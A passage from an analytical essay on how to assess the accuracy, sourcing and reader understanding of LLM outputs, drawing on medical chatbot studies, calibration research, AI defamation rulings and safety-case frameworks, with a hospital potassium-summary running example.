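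*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) applied claim checking to long answers from 11 open models, and the results depended heavily on the choice of questions. For Qwen3-32B, the checkers found support for 75 per cent of claims on one test, 65 per cent on a second, and 37 per cent on a third whose topics came from real conversations with chatbots. A single "factuality rate" for a model therefore means little without the questions used to measure it.

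Chakrabarti also found that errors cluster. In the larger Qwen3 models he tested, an unsupported claim was up to 1.7 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, because each sentence becomes input for the next. Semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower on these follow-on errors than on the first error in a run, so it flagged them less strongly. For example, once a biography has given someone the wrong profession, the model can describe the wrong career quite consistently.

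His data don't fully support his main claim that bigger models are less reliable. On one test, 11.1 per cent of Qwen3-32B's claims lacked support at the start of an answer, and the rate rose by 153 per cent by the end, to about 28 per cent. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started at 63 per cent and rose by only 14 per cent, to about 72 per cent. Qwen3-32B got worse faster but was still far more accurate at the end.

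The FACTS Benchmark Suite, a maintained benchmark that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in December 2025, tests how accurately models answer from memory, with a search engine, about images, and from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8 per cent overall. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so its score is a baseline from late 2025 and a poor guide to what the best systems can do in October 2026. The separate test scores are more useful to a hospital than the average, because a model that summarises patient charts must stick to the supplied document and rarely has to recall trivia.

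### What a summary keeps

A summary can pass claim checking and still mislead, for example when the chart supports every sentence but the summary omits the note about the damaged sample. Finding such omissions requires going through the source and checking whether its important points appear in the summary.

The oldest automatic scores count shared words. One version of ROUGE finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, calculates what fraction of each text that sequence makes up, and combines the two fractions into a score from 0 to 1. "The sample was damaged" scores 0.89 against the reference "The sample was not damaged", although it says the opposite. "Red cells burst in the tube" scores 0.2 against "The sample was haemolysed", although a doctor would learn the same thing from both. Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.3 as correct, so they would accept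 the sentence that contradicts its reference and reject the one that agrees with it.

*Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* proposes a metric called EntQA that checks for clinically important items instead. It measures how well a summary covers the patient's details and how well it addresses the diagnostic question, and it lists which items are present and which are missing. The researchers tested whether it could separate good summaries from bad ones using seven versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the chart with the damaged sample, a list of missing items would be more useful to a doctor than a score of 0.8, because it would show that the haemolysis note had been left out.

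A summary of a patient's chart can include every important item but get the relations between them wrong. For example, "The first sample was sound and gave 6.1, but the repeat was haemolysed and gave 4.4" reverses the chart's conclusion by swapping which sample was haemolysed. Mutual entailment can't be the test, because a good summary follows from the chart but leaves out too much for the chart to follow from it. A hospital could instead write down the questions a doctor needs answered, such as "Is the latest potassium reading trustworthy?", answer them once from the chart and once from the summary, and compare the answers. This tests only the parts of the meaning that whoever chooses the questions decides to include.

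### What a citation can establish

Many chatbots now attach sources to their answers. A reader who wants to rely on such an answer needs to check that each source exists, supports the sentence it is cited for, and is correct. For example, the article Luke read about Peano exists and supports his text message, but the article is wrong.

Checking a citation takes more work at each stage. A program can look up a title or web address in seconds. Someone then has to read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim, including any dates, places and qualifications. A page on Arizona's old signature rule, for example, supports an answer that is now out of date. Checking whether the source is right requires independent evidence, which two citations don't provide if both rely on the same press release.

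In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers rated 250 chatbot answers to health questions and judged about half of them problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. The researchers had chosen prompts likely to provoke errors, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but can't show how often ordinary questions get bad answers. The margin of sampling error, about six percentage points, therefore applies only to prompts of this kind. The answers also came from models available in February 2025, which their developers have since replaced several times.

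In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent, and 20 per cent contained a major inaccuracy. If the 45 per cent includes all of these answers, at least 6 per cent had both problems, and as many as 25 per cent had bad sourcing without a major inaccuracy. Readers of the latter might well have learned something true but couldn't have confirmed it from the source given. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

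Those answers are also more than a year old. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a smaller test in which its staff asked chatbots about faked content and false claims then circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Before a correction was published, a model might have had no reliable source to find, but the models that repeated a claim afterwards either didn't retrieve the correction or didn't use it. Like the *BMJ Open* prompts, these questions covered things that people already get wrong, so the results don't give a general error rate.

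### What a proof proves

In mathematics, people can check a generated argument without trusting another model or a document. They write the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how often it would find the same one again.

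Formal proof is the strongest test available for a generated statement, and it scales well. A referee might need months to work through one long argument, whereas Lean can check a formal one by computer without a referee. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of which include Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

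Lean checks the derivation of a formal statement, but people read the English sentence at the top of the manuscript, so someone still has to confirm that the two mean the same thing. Their meanings can differ even in simple cases. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives a result. One can therefore prove in Lean that there is a number x for which 1/x = 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who takes the statement in its usual mathematical sense will believe something false.

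A formal statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a short, valid proof, because there are no such primes. If a translator accidentally adds a condition that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of almost any conclusion drawn from it.

The risk grows with the number of definitions that a statement uses. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a proof of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, for a class called CM abelian varieties. To state that result in Lean, someone has to define the varieties, the property that makes them "CM", and the classes that the conjecture is about. A mistake in any of those definitions changes the meaning of the theorem, even if every step of the proof is valid.

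Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, since a statement may fill one page and its proof hundreds. But it requires a mathematician who knows what the claim should be. At an hour each, 722 statements would take one person 18 working weeks to check. A language model could speed this up by translating the formal statements back into English, but this again raises the problem of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

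Outside mathematics, engineers can prove how software will behave. A hospital's engineers could replace the model with a simple program that copies the figure from the potassium field into a fixed sentence, and prove that the program never changes the figure. That would rule out miscopied readings, but the program would still print "Potassium was 6.1" for the patient whose blood cells burst.

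## Does an accurate output inform the person who reads it?

Suppose the repeat sample comes back normal and the screen shows "Potassium was 4.4". The sentence is true and the record supports it. It informs the doctor only if she understands which patient and sample it refers to, and believes it for a reason connected to its truth.

If the person asking leaves out a relevant fact, the answer may be correct only for someone in a different situation. A reader can also misread a correct answer, or reject it because she distrusts chatbots. If she believes it only because it is well written, she would have believed "6.7" just as readily. Weaver's effectiveness problem covers some of this, but he asked only whether the receiver acts as the sender wants, which people can do without learning anything.

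### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

The best evidence of how much can get lost between an output and its reader comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others, who hadn't seen those answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

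Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models 60 times.

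| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if the chatbot users succeeded 34 per cent of the time, the control group succeeded about 48 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks, which understates the control group's advantage in naming conditions.

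### Where the exchange broke down

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations. About 26 points of the fall from 95 per cent to under 35 therefore occurred before a relevant condition reached the screen, and at least another 34 occurred between the screen and the participant's final answer.

To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

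Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, and received opposite advice. According to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the model told the user who wrote "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and told the user who wrote "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the mistaken reply, in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It didn't ask any questions, whereas a doctor would have asked how suddenly the headache began.

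The second loss happened after the models answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, which gave the models' longer lists more chances to match.

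Some answers are hard to use even if every sentence is accurate. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models advise patients on where to seek care, describes replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Someone who felt faint might read such a reply and still not know whether to have a snack or call an ambulance. *CARE-Bench* suggests that when a patient's description is vague, a model may do better to ask a few targeted questions and add a brief safety warning.

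Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants using those models scored under 20 per cent on the scenarios. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and their results across the scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants.

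### Newer models and better-informed readers

All three models are now out of date. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that current models are significantly better at health questions, and Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, as saying that people might talk differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users will also do better. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner who worked on the study writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. As of October 2026, there was no known repeat of the study with human participants and 2026 models, though the team plans similar studies in other countries and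 languages.

In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48 per cent of cases correctly and the models 27 per cent, although the physicians took 40 per cent fewer turns. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had seven models reconstruct 1,000 published cases through conversation. The best model was at least partly correct in about 54 per cent of cases and the worst in 22 per cent. The physicians' advantage suggests that models could get better at asking questions, but Bean and colleagues' results cast doubt on simulated patients as a guide to real ones.

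Most medical tests of language models present a case that somebody has already put in order. A patient arrives with a worry and a story, and doctors turn that story into a case by interviewing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this stage, which those tests leave out, the "preformulation gap".

Current tools can fail even when given a complete case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as strokes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures are partly due to how researchers test the tools.

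People with medical training can gain a lot from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than most people which findings to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

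However, training doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised pilot, found that access to a model did not make student teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. The teams often left decisions to the model, and in 3 of 18 scenarios every team with a model chose a wrong answer. Students became more confident whether or not they had used it.

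### What a model's wording conveys

One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model's wording conveys its actual confidence. The 301 American participants read answers that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice questions, or that GPT-4o mini gave to trivia questions. These models are also out of date.

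For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, but not these numbers, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into bins according to confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

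ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in the m-th bin, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, and 60 per cent of them are right. The reader is 50 per cent sure of each of another 100, and 45 per cent of those are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.175.

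A well-calibrated reader may still be unable to tell which answers are right. If a model is right 55 per cent of the time, someone who says "55 per cent" about every answer has no calibration error, but also no idea which answers to trust. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Answers from | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
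|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal numbers distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, perhaps less often than readers were used to. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

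In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each came in a long version, a short version and one that gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Readers were more confident when the explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the versions with no explanation. A reader who accepts a true answer because the explanation is long has a true belief, but an equally long explanation could have led her to accept a false answer.

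Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's confidence, p. The system would write "not sure" when p is at or below a lower threshold, "sure" when p is above an upper threshold, and "somewhat sure" in between. They kept only the ratings for which the wording had happened to fit this rule. In that subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

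The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39 per cent of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who has another way of finding out, such as a doctor who can order another blood test.

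Such a system can only pass on whatever confidence the model has, so it would write "sure" beside a confident error.

### General warnings and distrust

Companies more often attach a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't show a reader which answers are wrong. If it lowered all her confidence ratings by ten percentage points, it might correct some overconfidence, but her AUROC wouldn't change because the ratings would stay in the same order. It might also lead her to reject a true answer.

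Many patients already say they distrust models. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one clinic, patients' median confidence rating for recommendations was 5 for doctors, with or without a model's help, and 2 for models. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, likewise reports experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. This evidence is mostly about what people say they would do. Such distrust is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' results, because someone can distrust chatbots in general and still find a particular explanation convincing.

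### When is an output a statement of fact?

Courts have had to decide whether warnings change how a reader should interpret an output. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

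Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if it could have been "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood ChatGPT's output that way. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that chatbots make things up, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the data behind the version he was using. He sat on the foundation's board, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

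The court gave other reasons, including that OpenAI had not been negligent. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, an overview for lawyers, interprets the decision to mean that OpenAI's disclaimer stops any reasonable reader from taking the chatbot's outputs as assertions of fact. That interpretation is too broad, because it would also apply to true outputs, which carry the same disclaimer, and many people use ChatGPT to look up facts. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a narrower ruling about what a reader in Riehl's position could conclude "under the circumstances". Under that ruling, the same sentence might count as a factual statement if ChatGPT showed it to a neighbour of Walters who had no particular reason to doubt it.

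Two later rulings went against Google, though neither settles the matter. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with Google's search results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

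In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the commentator Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI falsely accused him of serious crimes. Google doesn't claim the accusations are true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that at this stage Starbuck only had to allege facts that could conceivably support his claim, so the judge hasn't found Google liable.

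Starbuck's evidence includes an output according to which the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this output while calling the others false. The judge declined to assume that every output was false, because at this stage a court has to draw inferences in the claimant's favour. The figure would still be poor evidence at trial unless the model had access to Google's usage records.

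### Whose job is it to understand?

Google's argument in Munich has some force. Readers can check sources, as Riehl did. No developer can make people read carefully. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study even seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model. We don't usually blame a medical textbook when a reader uses it to misdiagnose himself.

But Bean and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the control group contained the same kinds of people. They had the same responsibility for understanding what they read, and they were better at naming relevant conditions with search engines and ordinary websites. Careless reading alone can't explain that difference.

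In *Google liable for hallucinations*, Marcus argues that companies can't advertise their systems as cleverer than experts and then blame users for believing them. His post is a polemic, but the purpose for which a company offers a product does affect which users it has to plan for. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. People making that decision often don't know which symptoms matter, so a chatbot that works only for people who do know fails at an ordinary use.

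Adam Mahdi, the senior author of Bean and colleagues' study, compares the testing chatbots need to clinical trials of new medicines in University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). On this view, developers should test a chatbot with the kinds of people who will use it. A hospital system for doctors can reasonably display "K 6.1, haemolysed, repeat", because doctors know what this means. If the hospital sends the same text to the patient's phone, the text is just as accurate, but the patient may not realise that the result is unreliable and that he needs another blood test.

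## What must an assurance case for generated information show?

A hospital that has tested a chatbot with its intended readers still has to explain why the results justify using it. Safety engineers put that explanation in a safety case, which is an assurance case about harm. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and the offshore oil, rail and construction industries followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that requires a safety case to show, with argument and evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

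A general-purpose language model has no specific application until someone gives it one. One response is to classify the model's outputs and ask what effects each kind could have.

### Four kinds of output

*A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025) sorts outputs into four types. The ward examples in the table are invented.

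| Type | On the ward | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-level: people take it for a direct observation | A synthetic heart tracing | Someone believes that a machine recorded it |
| Knowledge-level: it states facts | "Potassium was 6.1" | The statement is false or misleading |
| Decision or action plan: it recommends or makes a choice | "Treat for high potassium now" | Following it harms the patient |
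| Control token: it operates a system or gives access to one | An order that starts an infusion pump | The pump gives a drug that nobody should have given |

One output can belong to several types, as Tong and colleagues accept. For example, "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" states a fact but also comes close to recommending treatment, so a hospital would be wise to apply the stricter requirements for decisions.

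They also separate process risk, which comes from how people build or operate a system, from outcome risk, which comes from what its outputs do in the world. They put outcomes first because a perfectly transparent model can still produce harmful text, and a carelessly built one may do little damage. This ranks hazards sensibly, since an omitted haemolysis warning matters more than a gap in the supplier's paperwork. It is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to switch the system on, because most of the outcomes haven't happened yet. To estimate how likely they are, the staff need process evidence about how the supplier built and tested the system. Tong and colleagues do list process failures that make each bad outcome more likely, so they differ from traditional safety engineers mainly in emphasis.

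The framework gives duties to four groups. For factual statements, developers should reduce errors; deployers, here the hospital, should limit the system to suitable tasks, warn readers and link to sources; and users should verify anything important. For advice and decisions, the deployer often has the main responsibility and must test the system in its own setting and arrange human oversight where the stakes are high. Regulators can require a way to appeal. The model itself has no duties, because Tong and colleagues want a person to be answerable at every step.

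The user's duty to verify is the weakest part of this scheme. Many participants in Bean and colleagues' study could not tell which of a chatbot's suggestions to take seriously, and a warning would not have taught them how to. Tong and colleagues partly concede this by putting the main burden on providers, because users may overestimate a model's accuracy.

Their paper carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' views, and it is not a standard, despite its title. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, authorised P3396 in September 2023 as a project to write a recommended practice. The AI Standards Hub's entry, *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, still listed it as pre-draft in June 2025, and IEEE's AI standards committee still listed it as a project in June 2026. A hospital can use the four types but can't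 yet claim to comply with P3396.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its generative AI profile, a voluntary guide, in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks, including "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false content, and problems in how people interact with AI systems, such as over-reliance. It suggests actions for each risk but doesn't specify how often a hospital summary may be wrong.

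### What testing can't replace

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as good reasons to believe that a system will never cause certain harms, or will cause them very rarely, and they insist on a figure for "rarely". For catastrophic failures in airliners, the figure is about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish it by testing alone, because a billion hours is about 115,000 years.

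Before the final tests begin, aircraft engineers gain confidence that a system has few or no faults by understanding its design. They identify the hazards, work out what each part must do to prevent them, and show that the part does it.

That prior confidence makes the tests much more informative. If someone knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is about 50 per cent. But if engineers already have 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no faults, n hours without failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently have this kind of confidence in a language model, because its inner workings come from training rather than design, and people can't inspect them in enough detail.

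They therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers do understand. They call this the dependability perspective. Under the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the model itself reliable through careful training and testing. They expect most real systems to combine the two.

On the ward, a conventional program could extract the number from each generated sentence, compare it with the database, and block the sentence if they differ. The engineers wouldn't need to know how the model produced the number. Placing the patient's record in the model's input also makes invention less likely, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the retrieval step can fetch the wrong document. If it fetches another patient's chart, a faithful summary of that chart would still pass a comparison with it. Bloomfield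 and Rushby don't expect a human reviewer to catch everything, since people who supervise automated systems tend to ignore them or trust them completely.

Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that a language model's statements are "simply unconnected with the way the world works", although they allow that implicit models of the world may emerge from training. The Othello experiments make the first claim hard to defend in general. But Bloomfield and Rushby's engineering advice doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a model accurately represented how potassium affects the heart, the hospital still couldn't inspect that representation well enough to rely on it.

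They also don't demand aviation standards for everything. Where failures do only modest harm, they accept that statistically valid tests might be enough, if someone can justify the assumptions behind them. The usual benchmarks don't qualify because their questions are not a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use.

### From the model to the ward

Much recent work on AI safety examines a model before anyone has decided where to use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety and contrast it with the "downstream" safety of a system in its context of use. For example, whether a model would explain how to make a bomb is an upstream question, and a good answer to it is no evidence about the downstream question of whether the model's summaries mislead the doctors on one ward.

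Habli and colleagues try to join the two in one safety case. Their BIG Argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") has four linked parts:

- The ethical argument is about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Patients whose veins are hard to find have more damaged samples, so they might bear most of the false alarms.
- The system argument covers the whole arrangement on the ward, including the laboratory link, the screen, the doctors and what happens when something fails.
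- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model that someone has trained or adapted for one task. Habli and colleagues suggest that the case for retrieving patient records could go here.
- The general-purpose model argument covers the underlying model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the developer.

Hospitals usually buy access to a model whose training data and internal numbers they can't see. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, extend the BIG Argument to cover engineers in this position. They warn that the way developers build such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for one context of use.

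In a later paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the safety cases that AI developers and alignment researchers have proposed since 2024. The argument in these cases is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before development and continue until the system is retired. A hospital can't change how a developer trained the model, but it can choose between models, decide what the assistant may say, and plan for the supplier replacing the model with a new version.

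There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they look reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they work. A safety case can also turn into paperwork, which was one criticism made after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, a post for the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Alexander (2026) says the value of such documents lies in what people discover while producing them. If a hospital asked a language model to write its safety case, the hospital might get a convincing document without anyone having learned where the system could fail.

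### A case for potassium summaries

Alexander says that summarising the results of medical investigations needs more care than generating a stock photo. He advises building a wider system around the model to prevent likely failures and detect the rest.

Suppose the assistant receives one patient's potassium results, with the sample times and haemolysis indexes, and writes a summary of one or two sentences for the doctors on an adult ward, without advice about treatment. The top claim of the assurance case might be that a doctor who reads the summary will know the patient's latest potassium result and how far to trust it.

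Engineers often look for hazards by applying guide words to each output, asking what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest new words for AI, such as "biased" and "offensive". For this assistant, "incomplete" would be more useful, because it would lead engineers to the missing haemolysis warning. A "late" summary might present yesterday's sample as current, and an "absent" one might lead a doctor to assume there was nothing to report.

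The table divides the top claim into five smaller ones. A defeater is a fact that would undermine a claim even though the evidence for it looks sound.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Intact data: the model receives what the laboratory sent | Checksums and reconciliation with the laboratory's copy | The data are intact but belong to another patient |
| Correct meaning: the sentence gives the right test, value, unit and time | A program compares the figures, and doctors read a sample of sentences | The sentence says "stable", which doctors interpret differently |
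| Truth and support: the record supports the sentence, and the value matches the patient's blood | Claim checking against the chart, and repeat samples | Blood cells burst, but the analyser gave no haemolysis index |
| Fit to context: the summary includes what this doctor needs now | Tests on damaged samples, missing results and patients with kidney disease | A newer result arrived after the model wrote the summary |
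| Reader's understanding: the doctor draws the right conclusion | A trial in which doctors read summaries and say what they would do next | Doctors on a busy night shift read only the first sentence |

Each row of the table needs its own evidence. Low semantic entropy, for example, would show that the model keeps giving the same answer, but any of the defeaters in the table could still apply.

The case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed case for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without any argument connecting that evidence to the claim. On the ward, repeat samples support the claim about truth only if a doctor draws them soon after the originals, because potassium can change within hours. They also support it only for the patients who were retested. If doctors repeat a test only when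 a result looks odd, the comparison misses false results that looked normal.

Each defeater gives the engineers something to change. They can match the patient's number at both ends of the link, forbid the word "stable", and withhold the summary when the haemolysis index is missing. They can also show on the screen when the model wrote the summary, and put any warning in the first sentence. After each change, someone has to check whether it has created a new hazard. For example, a doctor who often sees a blank space where the summary should be may stop looking there.

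### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose the reconciliation works so well that the hospital can take intact data for granted. Of the summaries that remain, 99 per cent have the correct meaning. Of those, 97 per cent are true and supported. Of those, 95 per cent fit the context, and doctors correctly understand 90 per cent of the ones that do. These rates are invented, and each applies only to the summaries that met all the earlier claims. The share that meets all four is

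0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.82

Out of 1,000 summaries, 990 have the correct meaning. About 960 of those are also true and supported, about 912 of those also fit the context, and about 821 of those also inform the doctor. At least 90 per cent of the remaining summaries pass each step, but nearly one in five of the original 1,000 fail at one of the steps.

The hospital couldn't multiply the rates if it had measured each one separately on all 1,000 summaries. The same figures would then mean 10, 30, 50 and 100 failures. The number of successful summaries could be anywhere from 810, if no summary failed in more than one way, to 900, if the smaller groups of failures all fell within the largest.

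By this calculation, eliminating every mistake in meaning would raise the total from about 821 to 829. Raising the doctors' understanding from 90 to 95 per cent, perhaps by redesigning the screen, would raise it to about 867. An AI developer who works only on the model may never consider the screen, which is a good reason to build the assurance case around the ward.

Only some of the 18 per cent that fail are dangerous. A doctor who mistakes the time of a normal result may do nothing differently, but one who misses a haemolysis warning may treat a healthy patient. So the hospital also needs to record the type of each failure and how much harm it could have done.

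### What 300 clean tests show

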